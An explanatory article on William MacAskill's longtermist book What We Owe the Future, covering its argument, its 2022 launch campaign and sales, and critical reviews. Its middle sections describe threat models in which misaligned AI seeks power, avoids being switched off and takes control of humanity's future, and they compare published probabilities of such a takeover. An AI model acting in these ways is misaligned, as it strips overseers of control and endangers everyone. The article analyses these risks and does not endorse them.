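# What We Owe the Future: the August 2022 launch of William MacAskill's book on longtermism, and what followed

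## The book, its argument and the campaign that launched it

*What We Owe the Future* is a work of moral philosophy for general readers by William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at the University of Oxford. Basic Books published it in the United States on 16 August 2022, and Oneworld published it in Britain on 1 September. MacAskill argues that people alive now should give far more weight to those who will live in the distant future, and that actions taken now can make that future better.

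MacAskill was 35 at the time and well known as a founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others, and acts on them. In 2009 he and the philosopher Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective. In 2011 he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good and is named after the number of hours in a typical career. The movement began with poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms, as the philosopher Alice Crary recounts in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an otherwise hostile article. By the summer of 2022 more than 7,000 people had taken the pledge, according to *Want to Do More Good?*, TIME's cover story on MacAskill (Bajekal, 2022), and foundations close to the movement gave over $600 million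 in publicly listed grants in 2021.

Some effective altruists had meanwhile turned their attention to people not yet born. MacAskill calls the idea behind this turn longtermism, and defines it as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that it is the most important moral priority, a claim the book does not try to establish. On publication day MacAskill told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that he was defending longtermism in its "weak" form. Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, attributed that choice to marketing.

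### The three premises

The argument has three premises: future people matter morally, there could be an enormous number of them, and what we do now can improve their lives. *The Case for Longtermism*, an essay MacAskill adapted from the book for the New York Times, supports the first premise with the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle and leaves the shards. A child may cut herself on them next week or in a hundred years. The cut is equally bad either way, so when a harm occurs should not affect how much it matters.

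The example is easier than many of the book's cases because we assume that the child will exist whatever the hiker does. If humanity died out, the people of later centuries would never exist, and it is much less obvious that anyone would have suffered a loss. This problem belongs to population ethics, which asks how to value bringing new people into existence. MacAskill gives it a chapter and concludes that preventing sufficiently good lives is a moral loss, and that early extinction would therefore be an enormous tragedy. A reader could accept the point about the bottle and still reject that conclusion.

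The second premise is about numbers. The essay asks readers to imagine living every human life there has ever been, one after another. Around 100 billion people have lived since our species appeared some 300,000 years ago, and MacAskill puts their combined lives at about 4 trillion years, or 40 years each on average. For the future he makes two cautious assumptions: that humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and that the population falls to a tenth of its present size, which is roughly 800 million people. The sum is then

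800 million people × 1,000,000 years = 800 trillion years of life.

About 99.5% of all human life lies ahead (800 ÷ (800 + 4)). The first 0.5% of an 80-year life is roughly five months, hence the essay's image of present humanity as an infant.

The sum counts a million years from today, although 300,000 years of our species' assumed million have already passed. Subtracting those leaves 560 trillion years of human life ahead, or 99.3% of the total, so the correction hardly matters. The Bookseller's *William MacAskill on influencing the lives of future generations*, a trade-press interview from July 2022, has a larger version of the sum. It keeps the population at about 8 billion for a million years, which gives 80 trillion future people if each lives for a century, or ten thousand for every person now alive. The argument also works with a far shorter future, since another 500 years at today's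 population would contain as much human life as the whole of the past.

All of these figures depend on humanity surviving, which some readers of the essay doubted. One wrote in the newspaper's comments that they would be surprised if humanity outlasted this century. A longtermist can reply that a 1% chance of 800 trillion years of life is still worth 8 trillion in expectation, twice the life lived so far. But this reply makes the case depend on multiplying very large quantities by uncertain probabilities, and it doesn't show whether anybody can raise the probability of survival.

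MacAskill admits in the essay that his biggest reservation was about the third premise. Even if future generations matter, he was not sure what anyone could do for them.

### Two routes to a better future, and a test

MacAskill sees two ways of helping future people. One is to make sure civilisation survives, which increases the amount of future life. The dangers to its survival include existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. The other way is trajectory change, a lasting change in how good civilisation is while it survives.

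The earlier chapters cover trajectory change, and much of their evidence is historical. MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, morally or economically, and that if history were rerun, the world might have ended up with quite different values. If values depend that much on chance, it matters a good deal when they stop changing. He therefore worries about value lock-in, an event after which one system of values persists for an extremely long time, and he thinks advanced AI could cause one. In The Bookseller he compares the present to molten glass, which a glass-blower can shape into something beautiful or deformed until it cools.

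MacAskill considers engineered pathogens and AI the gravest extinction threats. He is more hopeful about the collapse of civilisation, from which he thinks humanity would probably recover. He also devotes a chapter to stagnation, a long period in which economic growth and technological progress slow or stop, and thinks it could plausibly last for hundreds or thousands of years. Stagnation that long would matter mainly because it would prolong humanity's exposure to the risk of extinction or collapse, and perhaps because the society that emerged from it would have worse values.

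MacAskill proposes a three-part test for comparing such different things. The *significance* of a state of affairs is the average value it adds while it lasts. *Persistence* is how long it lasts once someone has brought it about. *Contingency* is how much it depended on that person's action, and can be expressed as the share of that time the world would otherwise have gone without it. Multiplying the three gives the long-term value of the action.

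Suppose that a campaign wins a law which lasts for 1,000 years, and that without the campaign somebody else would have won the same law 50 years later. The law's contingency is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%, and the campaigners can take credit for 50 years of its benefits. If nobody else would ever have won it, they could take credit for all 1,000. This is why the history of abolition matters so much to the argument. If slavery was going to end anyway, the abolitionists brought the date forward, which was a great thing for the people they freed but did not change the far future. Contingency is also the hardest of the three to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Publishers Weekly's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), an early trade review, described contingency as whether an action would "address a real need", which is wrong because a need can be real even if others were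 about to meet it.

The practical advice at the end of the book is fairly conventional by the movement's standards. MacAskill thinks that choice of career affects a person's lifetime impact more than any other decision, and that donations do far more than changes in personal consumption. He advises people to act where the right action is reasonably clear, as with clean energy or preparation for pandemics, and otherwise to learn more and keep their options open. He does not rank the problems. When a reader raised this on publication day, he agreed that it was a gap, but said that he had written for somebody who thinks the whole idea of improving the long-term future is crazy, and that a ranking would have taken another few books.

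### How the campaign worked

MacAskill began work on the book in 2017 with a research team and wrote full-time from 2020. By his own account, the team did more work in total than he did. Nine people were on the team at different times, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, Stephen Clare, John Halstead and Luisa Rodriguez. Others checked facts or advised on style, and the writer A. J. Jacobs helped with the storytelling. Abie Rohrig joined after the text was finished to run the publicity. In Britain, Oneworld won the book in a contested auction and made it a lead title, and Riot Communications handled the public relations.

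| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March | MacAskill announces the book on the Effective Altruism Forum and asks for pre-orders |
| April | The pre-order drive continues inside the movement, and Rohrig collects ideas from forum readers |
| Mid-June | Planned start of the pre-order campaign to the general public |
| 5 August | The New York Times publishes MacAskill's essay online, ahead of the Sunday Opinion cover |
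| 8 August | The New Yorker publishes its profile online |
| 9 August | Ezra Klein's podcast interview appears |
| 10 August | TIME publishes its cover story online |
| 16 August | US publication |
| 1 September | UK publication |

The campaign started early inside the movement for a commercial reason. In *Announcing What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill (2022) told members that pre-ordering was probably the most useful thing they could do for the launch. The New York Times counts pre-orders as first-week sales for its bestseller list, so orders placed over four and a half months all count toward the same week. Booksellers also use pre-orders to judge demand. If a shop expects "just another philosophy book", it buys few copies, gives them little space, and may sell out just as the publicity arrives. This happened in 2014 to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI, after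 Elon Musk tweeted about it. Rohrig later explained that the American publisher of MacAskill's book had planned a print run of the usual size for philosophy, and that a reprint can take more than a month.

A place on the bestseller list was meant to bring more readers and press coverage. MacAskill cited a 2004 study in which a listing raised sales by 57% for first-time authors, and by 13 or 14% for books in general over their first year. He had already published *Doing Good Better* in 2015, so the smaller figure is the relevant one, and it is a modest return for so much effort. Attention was the more important goal, as the announcement made clear. MacAskill wanted to use the launch to promote longtermism, and hoped the book would do for future generations what Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* had done for animals.

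The organisers wanted what Rohrig called organic sales, meaning orders of 20 copies or fewer from individual accounts, and put off large giveaways until after publication. When one forum member suggested ways to push sales harder, another replied that a place on the bestseller list was not worth any damage to the movement's reputation.

### The essay and the two profiles

Three pieces led the launch in the American press, with quite different angles. MacAskill wrote the New York Times essay himself, partly as a conversion story. He had spent years raising money for bed nets and deworming medicine, with results he could point to, and the thought of helping unknown future people did not move him at first. He then sets out the premises of longtermism and the dangers ahead, with AI first among them. He reassures readers that longtermism does not require sacrificing the present, since cleaner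 energy and protection against pandemics would also help people alive today. He ends by arguing that the present is an unusual and precarious time and calling for a movement to stand up for future generations.

The New Yorker profile, "The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism", was the most searching of the three. Its author, Gideon Lewis-Kraus, spent several days with MacAskill and wrote about 10,000 words on him and the movement. Judging by the passages that forum members picked out, Lewis-Kraus was interested but wary. He reported that some dissenting members did not take the leaders' public statements at face value, and that a core group debated how to say that climate change probably mattered less than runaway AI "without sounding like denialists or jerks". He wondered whether a swim in a freezing lake with MacAskill had been a calculated opening move. He wrote that the movement could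 look like "a chipper doomsday cult" from outside, while its members felt they were only trying to divide limited resources sensibly. Most of the forum's commenters liked the piece, and one called it neither hagiography nor a hit piece.

TIME's cover story is warmer and more personal. Bajekal opens with the young MacAskill in a grocery store, agonising over whether buying a cheaper breakfast cereal might save somebody's life, and throughout the article she asks how much comfort a person should give up for others. She describes his years of depression, his bonfire parties and his decision to live on £26,000 a year and give away the rest, and she traces the effective altruism movement from a basement office to a glass-walled building in Oxford. A fairly small part of the article is about the book. Bajekal includes some criticism, such as the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's 2015 complaint that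 effective altruism either demands an overhaul of our lives or asks only for ordinary decency. She also names Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as one of the movement's two main donors.

She also discloses her connection to the movement. In 2014 she signed the pledge of Giving What We Can, which MacAskill co-founded, and by the time of the story she was giving away about 15% of her pre-tax income, mostly to charities the movement recommends. She had never been to one of its events or met its leading figures before reporting the story. The disclosure let readers allow for her sympathies, which they needed to do because a TIME cover carries more authority than a supporter's essay. Klein was also a sympathetic interviewer, and his endorsement appears on the American publisher's page for *What We Owe the Future*.

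### Reach, sales and the disputed budget

One enthusiastic reader kept a running list of the coverage on the forum. On 17 August, the day after American publication, it included 10 podcast appearances and 11 articles. By 23 September it had grown to 21 podcasts, 32 articles and 8 other items, including animations from YouTube channels, so most of the written coverage came after publication. The tally is probably a little low, since another reader immediately supplied an article that it had missed. It includes hostile reviews, as well as at least six pieces that MacAskill wrote or co-wrote for outlets such as Foreign Affairs, the BBC and The Atlantic.

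The book reached number 7 on the New York Times hardcover non-fiction list. The newspaper marked the entry with a dagger, which means that some retailers had reported bulk orders, and forum readers asked how much of the success came from the movement's own purchases. Rohrig replied that some events had bought copies for everyone attending, and that university groups had ordered copies for their autumn reading groups, partly to persuade the publisher to print more. He wrote that these purchases made up a minority of sales. Another reader pointed out that "minority" could mean 1% or 49%, and asked which. Nobody gave a figure or answered a separate request for an estimate of organic sales. In Britain, a bookshop's listing of the hardback, *What We Owe The Future* (2022), describes it as a Sunday Times bestseller but doesn't give a position. These placings show that the book sold unusually well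 for philosophy in its first weeks, but not how many copies it sold.

The cost of the campaign is even less certain. Émile Torres, a persistent critic of longtermism, put the promotional budget at roughly $10 million in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* (2022). In another article, Torres attributed the figure to a person with direct knowledge of the matter, who said that MacAskill had hired several public relations firms, one at $12,000 a month. The same person said that his team had "floated" a ceiling of $10 million, with some of the money coming from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

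Forum readers doubted the $10 million figure. One calculated that at $12,000 a month, spending that much would take nearly 140 firms working for six months each, and suspected that somebody had added a zero or two. The calculation is right but covers only agency fees, and a launch budget can also include advertising, events, staff and copies of the book. Another reader noted that the publisher may have paid part of the cost. In comments under the article, somebody from the book's team disputed its claim that MacAskill had never consulted five of the experts he thanked, but did not mention money, which is weak evidence either way.

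Riot Communications' work in Britain and Rohrig's job running the publicity are on record, and the campaign was clearly large. The $10 million figure comes from one anonymous source, who was describing an upper limit under discussion. Neither Torres nor the doubters produced accounts of what anyone spent.

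## What the book said about AI, and how high it put the risk

MacAskill makes his main argument about AI in the chapter on value lock-in, which begins in ancient China. Confucians, Mohists, Legalists and Daoists competed for influence until the Qin rulers, who favoured the Legalists, burned rival books and executed scholars. After the Qin dynasty fell, the Confucians slowly won over the court of its successor, the Han, and their school stayed influential for more than a thousand years. MacAskill concludes that a system of values can win partly by luck and then last a very long time. In the past, leaders died and rivals overthrew them, but he thinks advanced AI could put an end to both.

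### How AI could lock in one group's values

The chapter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Short summary of What We Owe The Future*, an unofficial forum digest, defines AGI as AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can and perform them at least as well. MacAskill adds in the book's online *End Notes* that many less general systems might together have the same effect.

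MacAskill first argues that AI could concentrate power. If software could do research, the number of researchers could grow much faster than the human population, and in several economic models that makes economic growth accelerate. He grants that the models depend on unsettled questions, such as whether new ideas are getting harder to find and how easily AI can replace other inputs. If growth did accelerate, whoever controlled the AI could become far more powerful than everyone else. He compares this to the East India Company, a private firm that in effect ruled large areas of India.

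MacAskill next argues that an AGI need not age or die, because people can copy software exactly and move it to new machines when the old ones fail. His example is the video game Pong, whose 1977 Atari version is still available online. A ruling group could use this durability by building AGI agents whose goals closely match its own, writing a specific vision of the future into an AGI's goals, or perhaps uploading its members' minds to computers.

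Finally, the group would have to get rid of its rivals, because competition is one of the main reasons values change. MacAskill thinks conquest may be the most likely way for one value system to dominate the world. After that, the ruling ideology could in principle last as long as civilisation does.

MacAskill reported the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates of when such an AI might be developed. She compared the computing power needed to train one with various biological benchmarks. Her best guess was a 50% chance by about 2050 and a 12–17% chance by 2036. Conservative assumptions moved the 50% date to 2090, and aggressive ones to 2040.

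The economist Robin Hanson agreed with most of the book but not with this chapter. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, which he posted on publication day, he argued that MacAskill had mixed up two processes. In one, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world and forbids any departure from them. In the other, nobody takes over, but values compete until the fittest are the most common. Most of MacAskill's dramatic claims depend on a takeover, and Hanson thinks immortality is nowhere near enough to produce one. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change, and software often changes too. The remaining route to a takeover is the scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a single AI very quickly outgrows all of humanity. Hanson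 has long been sceptical of that scenario.

MacAskill would like a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He also suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson also objected to these remedies, arguing that a central power strong enough to enforce them might itself freeze values for good.

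The objection to the cure is harder to answer. MacAskill partly anticipates it with what he calls the lock-in paradox, that we must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, but it remains unclear who would restrain the guardians of those institutions. Hanson's analogies seem weaker. Firms and nations change partly because new people replace the old, and software changes because its owners want it to. A ruler served by exact copies of one loyal AI would have much less trouble with such changes. But the ruler would still have to gain power first, and the chapter has little on how that would happen. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues more broadly that MacAskill needs society to be relatively easy to shape now and rigid later, and that both claims are contentious.

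### When the AI keeps the power

The chapter's other scenario is AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain control over humanity's future. The reasoning is that a capable AI might seek power whatever its final aim, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the AI has more resources and nobody can switch it off. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might seize all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. MacAskill notes that a takeover would not have to be sudden, and that many AI systems could carry it out together.

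MacAskill thinks it is a mistake to count AI takeover among the extinction risks, as writers on the subject usually do. Some takeovers would leave humans alive. Even if everyone died, AI agents would carry on building, researching and perhaps spreading through space, which would not happen after an asteroid strike. For him the question is "not whether civilisation continues but which civilisation continues". This makes AI takeover similar to a permanent human dictatorship, since in both cases the wrong values would control a future that may be very long.

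How bad an AI takeover would be depends on what the AI civilisation would be like, which MacAskill calls an open question. In a note, he says he feels clueless about one possible civilisation, a society of AIs that reason about morality and stay open to changing their minds.

### The numbers in endnote 2.22

MacAskill gives few of his own probability estimates in the main text. He put his estimates in endnote 2.22 on page 274, where he warned that he would probably disagree with several of them by the time the book came out.

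| Outcome this century | MacAskill's credence |
|---|---|
| Growth slows towards stagnation | 35% |
| Growth becomes faster than exponential, perhaps because of AI | 30% |
| Growth continues at 2–4% a year | 25% |
| A global catastrophe kills billions | 10% |
| Misaligned AI takes control of civilisation | about 3% |
| Civilisation ends in some other way | 0.1–1% |
| Value lock-in | more than 10% |

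The four growth and catastrophe scenarios are alternatives and add up to 100%, while the other rows can overlap with them. MacAskill puts the chance of lock-in at some point above 80%, provided that civilisation survives until then. He doesn't assume that a single value system wins, so this figure is not his probability of a worldwide AI dictatorship.

He also wrote that he worried much more about the lock-in of bad human values than about AI takeover. One reason is that he expected the future to be less than 1% as good as the best one we could feasibly achieve. If so, preventing the end of civilisation would save at most 1% of the best future's value, while changing civilisation's trajectory could in principle gain the other 99%. He added that it is often less clear how to improve the trajectory.

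MacAskill's New York Times essay had been more alarming. In it, he called advanced AI "chief among" the challenges that are at least as important as fossil fuels and often far more neglected. A few paragraphs later, he quoted his colleague Toby Ord's estimate, from *The Precipice*, of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century, and called that level of risk unacceptable. He didn't mention that his own estimates were lower.

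Ord's one in six (about 17%) covers every cause, including engineered pandemics (one in thirty) and unforeseen man-made risks (one in fifty), and every kind of permanent loss of humanity's potential. MacAskill's 3% covers only AI takeover, so the two figures don't show that Ord thought AI more than five times as dangerous as MacAskill did. Adding MacAskill's 0.1–1% for other ways civilisation could end brings his total to 3–4%, but this still leaves out a lasting human tyranny, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill includes that risk in his "more than 10%" for lock-in, and its share can't be worked out from the endnote. He does say that he rates the risks from AI and engineered pathogens "a bit lower" than Ord does.

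The essay's "chief among" is also compatible with a 3% risk of takeover, because he was referring both to losing control of AI systems and to bad political actors using them to entrench their power.

### Lifland's reply

Eli Lifland, a forecaster and member of the effective altruism movement, published the most detailed reply to these numbers in September 2022. He thought 3% was far too low and put the risk of AI takeover this century at about 35%. He reached this estimate using a framework from Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which divides the path to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

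| Step | Lifland's credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms people at tasks that bring power, makes and follows plans, and understands its strategic situation | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 85% | 68% |
| Building a version that doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that does but looks attractive to deploy | 75% | 51% |
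| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 46% |
| They permanently disempower all of humanity | 80% | 37% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 35% |

The result is sensitive to small changes. Taking ten percentage points off every step cuts it to 16%, and an average of about 56% per step gives MacAskill's 3%. Lifland first published 40% because he had multiplied the six numbers wrongly. He said that with more thought he could end up anywhere between 10% and 90%. Carlsmith's own estimate, which ran only to 2070, rose from 5% to more than 10% by May 2022. Two reviewers of his report gave 65% and over 77%.

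Lifland also cited Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with good track records, whose combined estimate was a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe. This is some evidence that his 35% was not an outlier, but he belonged to the group. He also cautioned against giving generalist forecasters too much weight compared with people who have studied the question for years.

Much of the disagreement was about when powerful AI would arrive. Lifland gave an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, meaning AI that changes the world economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He inferred that MacAskill's figure was about 33%, by adding the 3% for takeover to the 30% for faster growth. On these figures, Lifland also thought takeover more likely if transformative AI did arrive, at 44% (35 ÷ 80) compared with 9% for MacAskill (3 ÷ 33).

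Their disagreement about AI timing also partly explains why Lifland put the chance of stagnation at 5% and MacAskill put it at 35%. Lifland's 80% chance of transformative AI this century left at most 20% for a century of stagnation. But even without transformative AI, he thought stagnation only half as likely as MacAskill did, because countries could use technologies such as genetic enhancement to restart growth.

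MacAskill had explained his relative optimism to forum readers in August. He expected AI itself to help with safety research, doubted that progress would be extremely fast or AGI very near, and was not convinced by the arguments that alignment is extremely hard. He also thought that societies are very cautious about new technology and would react as AGI came closer. Lifland was more persuaded by one of Carlsmith's reviewers, Nate Soares, who expected governments and companies to handle AI about as well as they had handled COVID-19. I don't know how to settle this disagreement by reasoning alone, and much of the gap between 3% and 35% depends on it.

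He was also at least 95% sure that a civilisation run by misaligned AI would be bad, and rejected the idea that the value of an AI civilisation is an open question. He thought over 90% of takeovers by such AI would kill everyone or be about as bad.

Lifland also complained about a lack of candour. Somebody could finish the book, he wrote, with little idea whether to work on AI, clean energy or technological progress. If they then joined a university group or took a careers call with 80,000 Hours, they would find that most people there considered AI the top priority, often by a large margin. He guessed that about a quarter of such newcomers would feel they had fallen for a bait-and-switch, basing the figure partly on his own surprise at how much people talked about AI at his first conference in 2019. He preferred to give promising students *The Precipice*, where Ord sets out his estimates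 in a table. MacAskill praised the review as constructive criticism but said he was too busy to engage with it fully. Another commenter thought that publishing such estimates also has a drawback, since people had already anchored on Ord's one in six.

### Why the book gave AI so little room

MacAskill's general defence was that he was writing for newcomers. He also said that judging the size of the AI risk would take a book of its own, and that priorities might change within a few years and make the book outdated.

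MacAskill gave another reason in a forum reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had suggested leading with the danger of extinction instead of longtermism. The research group Rethink had tested messages and found that the educated public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk, while AI risk "doesn't do great". MacAskill added that many people hate the idea of AI risk and see it as a tech-industry obsession or a doomsday cult.

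The testing only weakly supported this. MacAskill said Rethink had asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers, and AI came last. He admitted that this didn't tell them very much, since Rethink hadn't tested a message about AI risk. Another commenter pointed out that two of the three most popular messages were mainly about risk.

In the same reply he wrote that the median view among people working on existential risk, himself included, was that the large majority of the risk came from AI. His figures in endnote 2.22 are consistent with this, since the 3% he gives for AI takeover is at least three times his figure for all other ends of civilisation combined. Lifland's complaint therefore seems fair. MacAskill stated his view openly in the endnote and on the forum, but a general reader was unlikely to look in either place.

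His better argument for leading with longtermism was that a movement should promote its goals and not just its current means. People who joined only to stop an AI catastrophe might lose interest if AI progress slowed. They might also overlook the possibility that engineers solve the alignment problem and somebody then uses AI to lock in poor values. He thought this possibility accounted for a large share of the value the future could lose.

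### MacAskill's views since 2022

In endnote 2.22, MacAskill preferred building up a movement and its resources to immediate work such as AI policy that would matter only if AGI came soon. But in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and was working on what he called "AGI preparedness" at Forethought, a research organisation. He recalled finding the 2012 and 2013 seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "pie-in-the-sky". He now thought he had been wrong about their influence, and that people who reasoned from the details of a technology had predicted events better than those who expected long-run trends to continue.

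*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. In the interview, MacAskill illustrated this by imagining the past century sped up tenfold, with people thinking no faster than they did. Hiroshima would have come about three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. The paper treats AI takeover, concentration of power and value lock-in as separate challenges, much as the book did. MacAskill now recommends slowing such an explosion down.

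His estimate of takeover risk has changed much less than his timelines. Later in 2025, in a forum exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, he called the risk "high, but not extremely high" and suggested a range of 1% to 40%. His own range was 1–10%, depending on the definition, which includes his old estimate of 3%. He now thinks powerful AI is much more likely to come soon, so an unchanged 3% would mean he had become more optimistic about how its arrival will go. An estimate of 10% would roughly match his view in 2022, when his numbers implied a 9% chance of takeover if transformative AI came.

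He still thinks survival is the smaller part of the problem. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, he says his views are close to a scenario in which humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, but the future if it survives would be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing every threat to survival would gain 2% of the value of the best future (0.20 × 0.10). Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would gain 72% (0.80 × 0.90), or 36 times as much. This compares complete solutions to the two problems, so it doesn't show where a donor's next million dollars would do more good.

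One essay in the series, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, again separates takeover from extinction and argues that events in our lifetimes could have lasting effects. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a Forethought paper, uses the prospect of lock-in this century to argue against the view that only reducing existential risk has lasting effects. MacAskill was still exploring these questions in October 2026, when he and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed the challenges beyond AI takeover, and whether donors should pay for AI labour during an intelligence explosion, in the Forethought podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*.

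### The credences beside the forecasts of late 2026

The book's growth scenarios have held up less well than its estimate of the risk of AI takeover. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the problem in Minsky's example. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

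Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Even those dates leave half a century for the effects to reach the economy before 2100, so stagnation is hard to defend as the most likely course of the century, and a 30% chance of faster growth now looks low.

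Still, MacAskill's scenarios were about economic growth, and AI that can prove theorems does not automatically raise it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly the effects arrive. If they are right, growth could stay at the usual 2–4% for some time even with very capable AI, and the scenario to which MacAskill gave 25% may deserve more weight than the shortest timelines suggest.

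## What reviewers praised and what they attacked

Admirers liked how practical the book made a very large moral idea seem. Oliver Burkeman, reviewing it for the Guardian on 25 August 2022, called it the most inspiring book on ethical living he had ever read. He thought its readers could stop agonising over every choice of groceries or transport and still do far more good. In *Review of What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2022) compared it to Singer's *Animal Liberation*, a comparison MacAskill had hoped for.

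Krister Bykvist, a philosopher at Stockholm University, wrote in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that MacAskill had made a good case for longtermism and explained difficult ideas clearly. But Bykvist found it odd, given the book's title, that MacAskill writes about the wellbeing of future people and never discusses justice between generations, since owing somebody something is usually a matter of justice.

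### Is it a loss if happy people are never born?

In his Boston Review essay *The New Moral Mathematics*, Kieran Setiya describes a choice between saving a million people today and taking 0.0001% off the probability of premature human extinction. He assumes that another 8 trillion people would live if humanity survived. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 trillion lives is worth 8 million lives in expectation, so a utilitarian, who adds up everybody's wellbeing, should let the million die. If we count only the 8 billion people already alive, the same reduction in risk is worth 8,000 lives, and saving the million is 125 times better.

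MacAskill doesn't ask anyone to make that choice, and Setiya grants that effective altruists need not be utilitarians. But the example shows how much depends on whether it is a loss if those trillions never exist. Many people feel it isn't. According to what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, so while we have reason to make people happy, we have no reason to create more people just because they would be happy.

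MacAskill's argument against neutrality starts with a couple who could have no child, a child with a mild medical condition and a lifetime wellbeing of 60, or a healthy child with a lifetime wellbeing of 80. If neutrality means that adding either child leaves the world exactly as good as before, the two births must be equally good. But nearly everyone thinks it better to have the healthy child, which is why doctors tell pregnant women to correct a vitamin deficiency. So at least one of the births must make the world better or worse.

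In a passage that City Journal quotes in its survey of the reviews, Setiya agrees that we should welcome people's existence once they are born, but denies that we should have seen their coming into existence as an improvement beforehand. He also finds it natural to think that a catastrophe killing 99% of humanity would be almost as bad as one killing everybody. MacAskill thinks extinction would be much worse, because no later generations would follow. City Journal's reviewer sided with MacAskill, asking how adding something good, with nothing bad attached, could fail to be an improvement.

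That question relies on a claim Setiya denies, but the argument about the two children does challenge his view. A defender of neutrality can answer that "neither better nor worse" does not mean "exactly equal". An extra £100 a year for doctors will not usually settle the choice for someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician, although being a doctor with the £100 is clearly better than being one without it. In the same way, having the healthy child could be better than having the child with the condition, while neither is better or worse than having no child. This avoids the contradiction but creates another problem. If a happy birth makes outcomes hard to compare, a policy that harms existing people might no longer count as worse once it also leads to a happy birth, even though the birth is not supposed to offset any harm.

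Bykvist thinks the rejection of neutrality is the one truly revolutionary idea in the book. Ordinary morality is about making things better or worse for people, and he holds that nobody is better off existing than not existing. He thinks a single chapter was too short to persuade readers who were new to population ethics and not already drawn to utilitarianism.

Part of longtermism could hold even if Setiya is right. MacAskill says in the book that someone who accepts neutrality might care more about how good the future is than about how long it lasts. Preventing extinction would still matter for the sake of people alive today, and perhaps for the art and science that would otherwise never exist. Preventing a lasting tyranny would also matter.

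Michael Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for the philosophy journal Utilitas, saw a problem even with improving the quality of future lives. Almost any policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and so changes who is born. If a policy leads to Bob being born instead of Angela, Bob may have a happier life than she would have had, but the policy has not made anybody's life go better. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it leads Plant to conclude that MacAskill's third premise, that we can make future people's lives go better, seems to be false.

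Taken strictly, the reasoning would excuse even policies that few people would call harmless. One forum member replied with the example of a government that buries millions of landmines set to explode in 200 years. The policy would also change who is born, so the victims could not complain that they would otherwise have had better lives. It seems more sensible to say that a future with worse lives is worse, whoever lives them, and someone can say that without believing that a future with more people is better.

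### Scott Alexander stays in World A

MacAskill tentatively favours a theory close to the total view, on which the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing. The theory leads to a famous problem, the Repugnant Conclusion. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the problem with a series of imaginary worlds where happiness runs from -100 to 100 and people at zero don't care whether they live or die.

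| World | Population | Happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion | 100 | 500 billion |
| B | 10 billion | half at 100, half at 80 | 900 billion |
| C | 10 billion | 95 | 950 billion |
| Two rounds later | 40 billion | 85 | 3,400 billion |

World B seems better than World A because it adds 5 billion happy people and harms nobody. World C seems better than World B because it is more equal and happier on average. If we repeat these steps enough times, we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and we seem to have accepted that it is better than World A.

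Alexander ends with a trillion people at a happiness of 0.01, but their total happiness is only 10 billion, a fiftieth of World A's. It would take more than 50 trillion such people to exceed World A's total. Correcting the number doesn't help anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion, since a large enough population always exists in theory.

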